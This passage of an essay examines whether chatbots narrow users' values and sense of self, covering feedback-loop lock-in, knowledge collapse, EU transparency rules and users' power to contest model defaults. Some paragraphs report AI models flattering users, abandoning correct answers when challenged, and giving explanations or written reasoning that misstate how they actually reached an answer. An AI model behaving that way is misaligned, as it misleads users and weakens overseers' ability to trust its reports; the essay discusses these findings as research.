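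The changes in the trend's slope are better evidence, but one of the three was not robust. For the last GPT-3.5 update, other measures of variety gave no significant results, and one pointed upward.

The last test followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for language, time, message length and other differences. The researchers ran it with six combinations of measure and data. All the estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and neither used the main measure. Among less active users, variety tended to rise with use, perhaps because people who found the chatbot repetitive stopped using it, or because new users were still discovering what it could do.

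Even a robust fall in variety at each switch to a new version would not show that a feedback loop between models and users had caused it. Versions differ in many ways, any of which could change what people use them for. OpenAI also gave September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for both GPT-3.5 updates, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so text that ChatGPT had influenced could have entered those versions only through later-stage training. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occur. The topics people raise also don't show how firmly they hold a belief, so the analysis could detect a narrowing that might come before lock-in, but not lock-in itself.

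They suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised trials. Outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

### Knowledge collapse

People's views could also narrow without any retraining, if they stop looking for anything the models leave out. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. The second part of the definition matters because a book can be lost in practice while a library still has it, if nobody thinks it is worth opening.

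Peterson represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn from the full range, to learn more cheaply from an AI that covers only the middle, or not to learn at all. Their latest 100 findings make up public knowledge. Someone who brings public knowledge closer to the true curve earns a reward, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it. People estimate this value from the results of earlier rounds.

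With no discount on the AI, public knowledge ended up 0.09 away from the truth, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.22 when the AI was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50 percent cheaper. In these runs the AI left out everything more than three-quarters of a standard deviation from the average. An AI that covered everything within two standard deviations of the average did little damage.

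The narrowing kept getting worse only when new generations replaced old ones. Without this turnover, public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stayed stable. Each new generation assumed that the range of knowledge it inherited was the full range and searched only within it. Peterson notes that the generations need not be human, since an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited sources could have the same effect within days.

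This version of the loop bears more directly on self-formation than the lock-in model does, because it concerns which alternatives people can still see. A man who grew up before chatbots may know from experience that some people live in religious orders or on boats, even if no chatbot mentions it. His grandson may take the chatbot's list of good working lives as complete. But people in Peterson's model can also prevent the collapse. The faster they notice that rare knowledge has become more valuable, the less of it the group loses. That works for a patent or a scientific result, which rewards whoever finds it, but a teenager has no comparable signal that an unusual way of life would suit him.

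Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a route that doesn't require the AI to be biased. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared knowledge. For example, parents who discover how to settle a restless baby often tell other parents. If an AI gives them excellent advice about their own child, they have less reason to experiment, and shared knowledge stops growing. In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort. More accurate AI can therefore leave everyone worse off, though better ways of pooling what people have learned always help.

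*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of that model, accepts the mechanism but doubts that it will lead to catastrophe. It cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as partial evidence for the mechanism. It objects that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the economists assume AI cannot produce general knowledge. It also notes a long history of similar alarms. Peterson gives an early example from twelfth-century China, where Yeh Meng-te blamed the spread of books for a decline in scholarship because people no longer memorised and compared texts.

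### The "vicious cycle" in the news

The general press began to cover knowledge collapse in autumn 2026. In the headline of *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, published on the technology site TechRadar on 2 October, Cawley (2026) reported that research shows a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. The research was Wright and colleagues' count of 70 million claims, which the University of Copenhagen had publicised a week earlier in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

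That study did not trace any text from a model to a user and back, so it did not measure a cycle. It found that models' claims became more varied over time, which suggests the opposite of lock-in, and Wright and colleagues present this finding as weighing against predictions of knowledge collapse.

The cycle is a forecast by one of the researchers. In B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, Isabelle Augenstein says she fears that models will begin to learn from their own output, which is less varied than human writing. Her team's measurements neither confirm nor rule out this kind of model collapse.

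A faster loop may run through web search, because it doesn't require developers to retrain a model. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports simulations in which AI search tools retrieved AI-generated pages derived from earlier AI answers and became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. The simulations come from Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on visibility in AI search. Wright and colleagues found that search results make models' claims more varied, but if the Graphite result holds up, that benefit depends on who wrote the pages.

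### Several models instead of one

Having many different models might slow these processes. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among the models in each group, so each model in the group of 16 learned from a sixteenth of it. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers mixed, divided again and used for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times, and after each round measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia articles.

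The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Its average performance was the best only over fewer than four rounds with one family of models, and fewer than three with the other. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average. The group of 16 started badly but improved with time, and the best number of models kept rising as the researchers added rounds. With larger models and more data, the single model collapsed more severely. Mixing 10 percent genuine text into each round helped, but less than using more models.

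These models were tiny by current standards, and a model can predict Wikipedia well without representing many ways of life. The models in a group also learned from separate texts, whereas the large companies train on largely the same web text. Davey and colleagues found that different models' answers to a request are more alike than different people's. Five chatbots from five companies may therefore provide less variety than their number suggests.

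The lock-in equations similarly suggest that the overlap between models' training data matters, rather than the number of models on sale. Suppose the 1,000 users with trust weights of 0.04, whose product was 1.6, are split evenly between two language models. If each model learns only from its own 500 users, the product for each is 0.8, and both groups converge on the truth. But if both models learn from all 1,000 users, because everyone's text ends up on the same web, the product is still 1.6 and the split makes no difference.

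A model that adapts to one person is the extreme case of the splitting. With a single user, the product is λ1 × λ2, so lock-in requires at least one side to give the other's stated certainty more weight than its own evidence. That would be absurd for an ordinary model with a thousand users, but it is easier to imagine for a chatbot with a memory. When such a chatbot advises a man about a quarrel with his brother, it may rely almost entirely on what he has told it.

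### Why the loop may not close

The best reason to doubt the lock-in result is that trust may shrink as groups grow. If trust weights stay fixed as the group grows, the threshold becomes very easy to pass. With a billion users, a weight of 0.00003 on each side is almost enough to pass it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people scale down their trust in large groups, and that a poll of five million strangers may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

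Suppose instead that the language model trusts all its users combined as much as its own observations. Then λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the product is λ2. In that case, lock-in happens only if users trust the language model more than they trust themselves. Under the theorem, then, lock-in could be nearly unavoidable or quite rare, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured. The way models learn gives some reason to expect it to be rare, since a model learns the same proportions from a 60/40 split whether it sees a million texts or a billion.

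Users' own evidence may not be enough to prevent lock-in. The woman who is raising her nephew with her sister sees every day how he is doing, whatever a chatbot assumes about such households. But users in the mathematical model also make a fresh observation every round, and they still lock in once the product is above 1, because they give their own sound evidence too little weight against an echo that they mistake for other people's experience. Users' observations may not stay independent either, since people in the experiment by Glickman and Sharot came to see faces as sadder after working with a biased system.

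Talking to other people would not necessarily help. In the equations, adding trust between users can raise the largest eigenvalue but never lower it, because people then also double-count one another's conclusions. It would help if users told each other what they had seen instead of what they had concluded. "My nephew has settled in at school" is evidence a listener can count once, while "families like that are fine" may be something the speaker picked up from a chatbot. Users who knew that a chatbot had learned from people like them could also discount its agreement, which would lower λ2.

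Developers increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what most people believe, so this training adds information that does not come from opinion. Qiu and colleagues list such training, along with human fact-checking, among the forces against lock-in, but leave open how these forces interact with the feedback loop between models and users.

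Such training helps correct mistaken beliefs on some subjects much more than on others. A model that has learned to prove theorems can correct a popular mistake about probability, and one that can run experiments may correct mistakes in chemistry. No program can check whether a good working life leaves time for children, or whether two sisters and a boy are a family. A model's answers to those questions still depend on what people have written and what its developer decides to reward.

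## Whether users can contest or reshape what a model says

Premise 4 is that users cannot negotiate with models because models are invisible and incomprehensible. Fischer and de Boer also argue that influence runs almost entirely from the model to the user. Invisibility, incomprehensibility and one-way influence are separate problems. Someone can know that a chatbot wrote a text without knowing why it produced those words. Even a user who does know why may be unable to change what the chatbot writes for the next person. People can also correct an answer without understanding why the model gave it, like the man who told ChatGPT that he was a writer, not a photographer.

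When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, only approved developers could use it directly, so most people who read its text saw it in other companies' products. OpenAI had published no rules for what the model should say. People now talk to chatbots directly, give them standing instructions, and can read some of the rules that developers train them to follow.

### Knowing that a model is there

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in generated content so that software can detect it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies whose systems were already on the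 market in August had until 2 December to add the marks.

The duty to inform users does not cover autocomplete. In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that list autocomplete and automated translation among the systems that do not interact directly with people. The duty also does not apply when a person passes on a model's words, as when a customer service agent replies to a complaint with AI help. So the writer who accepts the suggestion "passionate about" in a job application gets no notice, although experiments have shown that suggestions can shift writers' opinions. A notice might not help her much, because she already knows that software is suggesting words but overlooks its effect on her.

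Fischer and de Boer were thinking mainly of people who read generated text, such as news articles. Publishers must now label generated text on matters of public interest, but a large exception covers text that a qualified person has reviewed (correcting the spelling does not count) or an editor has controlled, as long as somebody takes legal responsibility for it.

This exception makes sense because a reader who objects to a model-written article can still negotiate with its editor, who can reply to a letter or print a correction. But an editor who checks the facts in an article about housing may not notice that it treats every household as a couple with children.

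Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough for a chatbot. They call for reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with children, but also warn that people stop noticing a message that appears too often, an effect called "banner blindness". The teenager who asks what a good working life looks like might therefore get several reminders that he is talking to a machine, which he already knows, but he won't learn from them whose idea of work the answer contains.

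### Knowing why it wrote what it did

The woman who is raising her nephew may want to know why a chatbot assumed she had a husband. She could start with the developer's published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which defaults users may override, and Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for many of its instructions. Critics can use these documents to hold a company to its word. But the documents are unlikely to explain the assumption about a husband, because the model learned it from its training data and probably nobody at the company chose it.

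The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a common template. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five such summaries, although several major companies had released new models since the template appeared (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The Dublin research group behind that work, the AI Accountability Lab, also runs a tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. By December it listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the group could find none.

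In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AI Accountability Lab grades each summary on its transparency and on its usefulness to people who want to act on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, received an A and an A+. The researchers accuse most developers of box-ticking.

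Even a top-graded summary would do little for the woman with the nephew. Under the law, these summaries are mainly for people with legal claims, such as authors whose books a company copied. She might learn from one which kinds of websites the company had crawled, but not how those sites describe families. Somebody has to search the text itself to find that out. Deas and colleagues needed an open corpus to show that a filter had removed African American English from it.

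By one broad measure, AI companies have become less open. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. Some indicators were stricter than before, which may explain part of the drop. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

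According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure. Users who want to dispute a model's answer cannot cite a confidential report, although a regulator may learn a great deal from it.

Neither rules nor data show what happened inside the model when it produced a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by tracing the model's calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another determined that it had to end in 5, and together they produced 95. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the standard human explanation of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

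The same thing can happen with written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models may mention such hints more often. Still, if a chatbot's explanation is that it assumed a husband because many families in its training data have one, that is a plausible theory the user cannot check. The interpretability researchers could check it, but in 2025 their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

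### What one user can change

Contesting an output means challenging it, or the rules and data behind it, in a way that can alter it. A user can do this at several levels, which differ in how long the change lasts and whom it reaches:

| What the user does | How long the change lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects or edits an answer | For that text | The user and the text's readers |
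| Argues with the chatbot | Usually for that conversation | The user |
| Gives standing instructions or corrects its memory | Until the user changes them | The user |
| Switches to another model | While the user stays with it | The user, unless many others switch too |
| Adapts an open model | While somebody maintains it | Everyone who uses that version |
| Helps to set a model's rules | Until the developer revises them | Everyone who uses the model |

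Users can easily reject a model's answer, but it may still influence them. In the experiment by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, people's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. Rejecting an answer also doesn't change the model unless the company collects the rejection as feedback.

Users who argue with a model can usually change what it says, sometimes even when it was right. In the "FlipFlop" experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with known answers, then challenged their responses with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. These models are old, and later training has targeted the fault. Still, a chatbot's concession proves little, because a model that gives way to "Are you sure?" has responded to pressure rather than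 to an argument. That may not matter to the woman with the nephew if she gets a usable paragraph for the school newsletter, but it should matter a great deal to someone trying to find out whether her view of marriage stands up to criticism.

Instructions can move a model away from its defaults, but they work less well for unusual combinations of views. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models to write as people such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Models were 9.7 percent less steerable towards people whose views are uncommon in their group than towards typical members, and sometimes produced the group's stereotypical opinion instead. A model may therefore have difficulty writing from the point of view of a Republican who is starting to doubt the party's position on immigration, even when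 a user asks it to.

Models tend to portray minorities as outsiders see them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models answered as a member of a group, their answers were often closer to outsiders' guesses about that group than to what its members said. The models' answers also varied less than the members' answers.

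All these experiments gave the model little more than a label or a single opinion. Users can say far more about themselves, and this seems to help. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) found that models predicted a person's answers to poll questions up to 7 percentage points more accurately when also given some of that person's earlier opinions. A woman who writes three sentences about her household, her sister and the boy will probably get a better draft than one who writes "non-traditional family". She will also have done much of the describing herself, which is not a drawback for self-formation.

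Standing instructions save a user from repeating the same correction in every conversation. They may fade as a conversation gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two models, both now outdated, had drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. Giving a model a profile of the user can also make some models more likely to agree with her. The instructions apply only to her own account. If she writes that families come in many forms, that may shape her chatbot's answers for years, but it won't stop a neighbour's chatbot from assuming a husband.

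Switching to another model gives a user somewhat different defaults, but Davey and colleagues found that different models' answers are more alike than different people's. Users can change more by adapting an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues connected a large model to several small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. Adding another small model improved coverage of a group that the large one had represented poorly.

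A community that adapts an open model has more control than any user of a commercial chatbot, but it still starts with a model trained on somebody else's corpus. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Adapting a model also takes money and expertise. A broadcaster or a national consortium can provide these, but a teenager who dislikes a chatbot's idea of a good job cannot.

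### What many users can change

Users acting together have more influence on models than Fischer and de Boer allowed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. The company later said that it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this had probably contributed to the flattery. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but soon restored the older model for paying customers after protests.

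In the April case, users influenced the model in two different ways. People who pressed the thumbs-up button were reacting to one pleasant answer at a time. They did not know that their clicks would make the model more flattering for everyone, and nobody asked whether they wanted that. The people who complained gave a reason, and the company accepted it, so only the complaints resemble negotiation. But complaints need many people or publicity behind them to succeed, and a household of two sisters and a nephew is unlikely to have either.

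Some developers have asked the public for rules more systematically. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained one model on each constitution and compared the models.

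The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories covered by a test of stereotypes. On political questions the two models leaned in much the same direction, so public input had little effect on the political defaults that critics complain about most.

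The method also favours views that most people already accept. Voting revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers left out statements that divided them. They dropped a proposal that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that was nearly the opposite. This is a sensible way to write rules for everybody, but a principle that only one household in fifty cares about would fail unless the others sympathised with it.

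Little of the exercise reached ordinary users. The model was experimental, though Anthropic later added one principle from the public's list, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about its Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed with it, and changed some passages where they disagreed. In both cases the company decided what to ask and which answers to adopt.

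### Whether a chatbot answers to reasons

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between getting someone to do something and reaching an understanding with them. He argued that when people speak to reach an understanding, they implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they share with the listener, and that they mean it. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then owes her a reason.

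Monti argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) that chatbots cannot take part in this kind of exchange. To back up a claim, a speaker needs some contact with the world, a place in a society and a mind of her own that she can speak about sincerely. In Monti's view, a chatbot has none of these, and any support for its statements comes from the people who wrote its training text. It adapts to what users tell it and corrects mistakes they point out, but it cannot question the rules it runs on. If a developer forbids a word, the chatbot can't object to the ban and have it lifted. A conversation about values with a chatbot may therefore look like a dialogue, although only the human has any values to revise.

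Monti expects a linguistic form of value capture on a large scale, in which chatbots supply the ready-made values. Because chatbots can use subtle and varied language that fits each user, their influence is harder to notice than a step counter's. Monti also calls this a risk of domination as the philosopher Philip Pettit defines it, where one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. A company that filters certain opinions out of its chatbot's answers has that power over users who had no say in the filter.

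Parts of this argument are too strong. Current chatbots can criticise a rule while following it, and Anthropic's constitution says the company wants to know if Claude disagrees with it. Many people also follow rules at work that they cannot change. A call-centre employee cannot change the script she reads from, though she can argue about it with her manager or resign. Monti's claim about contact with the world also depends on a disputed theory of language. Models that run experiments or check their own proofs have some way to test what they say.

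The distinction between adapting and answering to reasons is useful even without that theory. A speaker who answers to reasons changes her mind for good reasons but not for bad ones, and the change carries over to what she says next. The models in the "FlipFlop" experiment often failed the first part of this test. Better models may pass it, but they would still fail the second part. An aunt who admits that she was wrong about two sisters raising a child will probably speak differently to the next relative who brings it up, but a chatbot that makes the same admission may add a husband to its description of another household a few hours later.

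That makes the company the better party to negotiate with. It can change what the model tells everyone, give reasons for its rules, and remember an objection. Monti thinks that giving users better explanations would at least treat them as people who are owed one. If the explanation came from the company, a user who found it unconvincing could also ask for the rule to change.

### Opacity, power or attention

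People are opaque too, even to themselves. In an experiment published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral principles, then secretly reversed some of the statements. Someone who had agreed that a form of government surveillance was acceptable might now appear to have agreed that it was wrong. When the researchers asked participants for their reasons, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

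People negotiate with one another even though they often lack accurate self-knowledge. A man who thinks that every boy needs a father in the house may have no idea where he got that belief. His niece can still argue with him, because he hears her, sees how the boy is doing and may change his mind. Fischer and de Boer themselves say that values which work unnoticed in a culture remain negotiable as long as one can talk to the people who hold them. This is a good point, but it concerns whether anybody can respond and has little to do with transparency.

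Power over a model would achieve more for users than an explanation of it. Suppose a chatbot printed a perfectly accurate account of its data and calculations beside every answer. The woman with the nephew would know why it had given her a husband and could discount the assumption, but the chatbot would still give the next household a husband too. Now suppose that nobody understood how the chatbot worked, but its developer had to change a default whenever an independent panel upheld a user's complaint. She could then contest the default in the full sense, much as a defendant can appeal against a verdict without knowing how the judge's brain works.

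Being free to ignore a model's suggestions, or knowing that they are slanted, does not help a person who sees nothing to object to. In the study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, people wrote with slanted suggestions that they were free to ignore. Some were also warned about the slant, but the warnings did not measurably protect them. The writers had no reason to stop at a particular phrase and ask whether it was true.

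Failing to notice the default is therefore probably the main obstacle for most users most of the time. People tend to notice a default when it misdescribes them, so the woman with the nephew sees the husband in her draft at once. A married mother of two who gets the same draft sees nothing unusual and has no reason to contest it, though she is the one who may come to think of her kind of household as the only normal one. People who do notice can correct their own text, but they lack the power to change the default.

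A user sees one answer at a time, so she cannot tell whether the husband in her draft was an accident or whether nine drafts in ten include one. Finding out requires collecting many answers or searching the training text. Hiding data and models from researchers therefore also weakens users, who might otherwise have had documented evidence to support their complaints.

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that users cannot negotiate at all. It is more defensible to say that users seldom notice the defaults that fit them, and that those who object can rarely change anything beyond their own conversations. Both claims describe current products and companies, and either could stop being true even if no one learns to read a model's weights.

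### Documentation, participation and questions

Fischer and de Boer propose opening every stage of a model's development and use to negotiation. Developers should document what data they collected, how they cleaned it and why they considered it useful. People without technical training should take part in testing, as long as this gives their communities real power. Users should know when they are dealing with a model, and be able to correct or delete data or refuse to have it collected. A model could also ask users questions in some situations where it now gives answers.

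Documentation mostly helps people other than a model's users, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. It has been more useful than its critics suggest, since much of the evidence on dialect filtering and political imbalance in training text comes from a few well-documented open corpora. The companies with the most users have so far published the least useful documents, so documentation remains largely untried as a remedy for the most widely used models.

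A user who exercises her right to keep her chats out of the training data protects her privacy, but her description of family life then can't influence the next model. People with unusual lives seem likely to be more cautious about their data than others where they have reason to fear exposure, and if they are, models will learn even less about them. Communities that collect their own text and license it on their own terms, as the Māori broadcaster does with speech, avoid part of this dilemma.

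Ordinary people have shown through public input that they can write workable rules for a model. But companies can ignore that input, so it does not yet meet Fischer and de Boer's condition about power. A standing panel could meet the condition if the developer had to adopt its decisions or publish reasons for refusing. The panel would also need places for groups that would otherwise be outvoted.

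Prompting users to ask questions addresses what they pay attention to, which the other remedies don't. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (Yamamoto, 2024) tested a mild version of this with 300 people in an online study in Japanese. Participants used a chatbot to form opinions on school debating topics, such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances. One chatbot only answered their questions. Another added a short summary of what a supporter and an opponent might think. Two others added only that some people were in favour and some against, leaving the user to ask why, and one of these also offered links for asking.

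People whose chatbot left this gap asked more questions and spent longer on the task than people who used the plain chatbot or received summaries of both sides. They also wrote longer opinions that took in more points of view than those of plain chatbot users. The summaries of both sides made no such difference, and people who received them put in about as much effort as those with the plain chatbot. Developers already train models to give balanced summaries, the usual remedy for bias, but people may read these the same way they read any other answer.

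Yamamoto places the idea among related experiments. Danry and colleagues found that people were better at spotting fallacies when an AI asked them whether a claim followed logically. Buçinca and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they had to think for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI, which will not encourage companies competing for customers to adopt those designs.

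None of these experiments concerned how to live, and a longer opinion about ambulance charges is not necessarily a better one. Participants had also agreed to form an opinion. A driver who wants an email to his manager in two minutes would reasonably find a series of questions irritating. Questions suit the teenager better, because he has not made up his mind and an answer may settle the matter too soon. A chatbot could ask him which adults he knows seem to like their work, and what they do all day.

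A chatbot's questions can convey assumptions as easily as its answers can. If it asks a man how he plans to combine his career with a wife and children, the question implies that a life includes all three, and he may be less likely to dispute this than if the chatbot had stated it.

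## Whether language models constrain the self more than other influences do

Parents, schools and newspapers also pass on prevailing views, and a child can do little to change what they tell the next child. If language models constrain the self only in that way, the worry about them applies to growing up in any society. Fischer and de Boer's conclusion therefore requires that models either constrain the self more than other influences do or replace influences that constrain it less.

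### Users who agree and users who disagree

Fischer and de Boer argue that a language model fails people whether they agree with it or not. Suppose a chatbot tells two brothers that a good working life means steady promotion. The older brother already thinks this, so he feels no tension that would prompt him to revise his view, and on Nietzsche's account a self that meets no resistance stops growing. The younger brother hates the answer but has nobody to direct that tension at. Fischer and de Boer illustrate this with harmful medical advice. A patient who gets it from a therapist can direct her anger at its cause by confronting the therapist, but a patient who gets it from a chatbot has nobody to confront.

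The same argument would count against most books. A reader who agrees with a career guide from 1955 feels no tension, and one who disagrees can't take it up with its dead author, yet few people think old career guides stunt their readers. The argument also doesn't cover people who neither agree nor disagree. If a teenager with no view of his own asks what a good working life looks like, a firm answer may settle the question too early, but it may also be the first definite view he has had to push against.

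Both halves of the argument treat the chatbot as the only influence on the user. But the older brother may agree with a chatbot and later quarrel with his wife about his working hours, and the younger brother can complain to him about the chatbot's answer. The argument therefore depends on whether people consult models instead of one another or as well as one another, which it does not establish. It may be entirely right about a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and to hardly anyone else.

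### Inherited language

Nobody invents the language in which they describe themselves. As an essay in Law & Liberty explains, someone who refused to speak as others do would have to stay silent or use a private language that nobody else could understand. The woman who is raising her nephew with her sister needs the word "family" even to complain about how a chatbot uses it. People also learn their values from others. In the essay's example, a lawyer overbills clients because that is what lawyers do. A lawyer who bills honestly also learned that norm from other people. On Heidegger's view, an authentic lawyer differs from an inauthentic one in recognising that she is responsible for letting the norm govern her.

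If that is right, a model can't be faulted just because its descriptions of life are second-hand. Fischer and de Boer accept most of this, saying that ideals do not come from nowhere and that nobody's choices are entirely their own. Their complaint is about what people can do with the language they inherit.

A child learns the word "family" from many speakers who use it differently. Her grandmother may not count two sisters and a boy as a family, while her teacher does, and the disagreement shows her that the word's meaning is open to dispute. She can join the dispute, because words change when enough people use them in a new way. Monti draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to explain why this matters most for evaluative words, which people use to work out what they need and want. Chatbots now supply such words to many people but do not use them to interpret lives of their own.

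People have learned words from dictionaries without harm, even though a dictionary, like a language model, has no life of its own to interpret. A dictionary gives several senses of a word and leaves readers to apply them, whereas a chatbot that tells a man his marriage is "unfulfilling" has already applied the word to him.

Everyone inherits language from others, so language models don't constrain people simply by handing down old language. They might still constrain people by handing down a narrower range of it.

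### A library, a newspaper, a friend and a recommender system

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. All of these let people use what others have learned, and some also condense it. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat and leaves out nearly all the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

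Farrell and colleagues' claim that models have no conception of truth and simply sample text is out of date, as it is hard to reconcile with models that now prove new theorems. But even if a model can prove theorems, its picture of family life can still come from what people have written, so the comparison remains useful for questions about the self.

| Influence | Reach | Whose words a person gets | How it responds to her | Whether it addresses her |
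|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | A town | Many named authors who disagree | Slowly, when librarians buy new books | No |
| Newspaper | A city or a country | A named staff, often with one outlook | Editors may print a letter or a correction | No |
| Friend | A few people | One person's | At once, and often lastingly | Yes |
| Recommender system | Hundreds of millions | Many people's, in an order that software chooses | Quickly, but to clicks and not to reasons | Only through its selection |
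| Language model | Hundreds of millions | Countless unnamed authors', in one voice | At once, but seldom beyond her own account | Yes |

Like language models, schoolbooks, scripture and television have reached wide audiences, each giving whole countries the same stories. A model learns from far more authors than any library visitor could read, but it combines them into a single answer. In a library, a reader who dislikes one account of marriage can pick up another and see that the two writers disagree.

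Farrell and Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, describe the result as a social relation between users and past authors that looks to the user like a relation with a machine. Researchers with the right access to a model and its training text can trace some of an answer to particular sources, but ordinary users don't have that access. Chatbots that cite web pages reduce the problem for matters of fact, but no chatbot cites a source for assuming that a woman has a husband.

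Models are more responsive than books. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) recall the story in Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that it will only remind people of things, and that they will come to depend on it. Later in the dialogue, Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text gets the same answer every time. A reader who finds an argument for having children unconvincing can ask a model for the best case against it, or ask how the argument applies to someone with a chronic illness, and get a reply within seconds.

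Recommender systems can adapt faster than language models. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, developers retrain large language models only at long intervals because of the cost, whereas the models behind social media feeds are cheap to update. But a recommender system responds only to what people do. A man who lingers over videos about divorce because his sister is getting one will see more of them, and he has no way to explain why he watched. In a survey of 963 Facebook users by Hitlin and Rainie, which Fischer and de Boer cite, 27 percent thought the categories the platform had assigned them were wrong, and 51 percent were uncomfortable that it had categorised them at all. A chatbot user can at least tell the chatbot that its assumptions about him are wrong, and why.

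A model resembles a friend most in how it addresses a person, answering her question about her job and her mother in words written for her. Schiller and colleagues argue that, unlike a human assistant, an AI assistant has no life or point of view of its own and can work only from the user's situation. They also draw on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people come to know themselves partly by being seen from outside, sometimes with shame. A friend who has watched someone for ten years might remark, "you said that about your last boss too." A chatbot with a memory may produce the same remark, but only from what the user chose to tell it.

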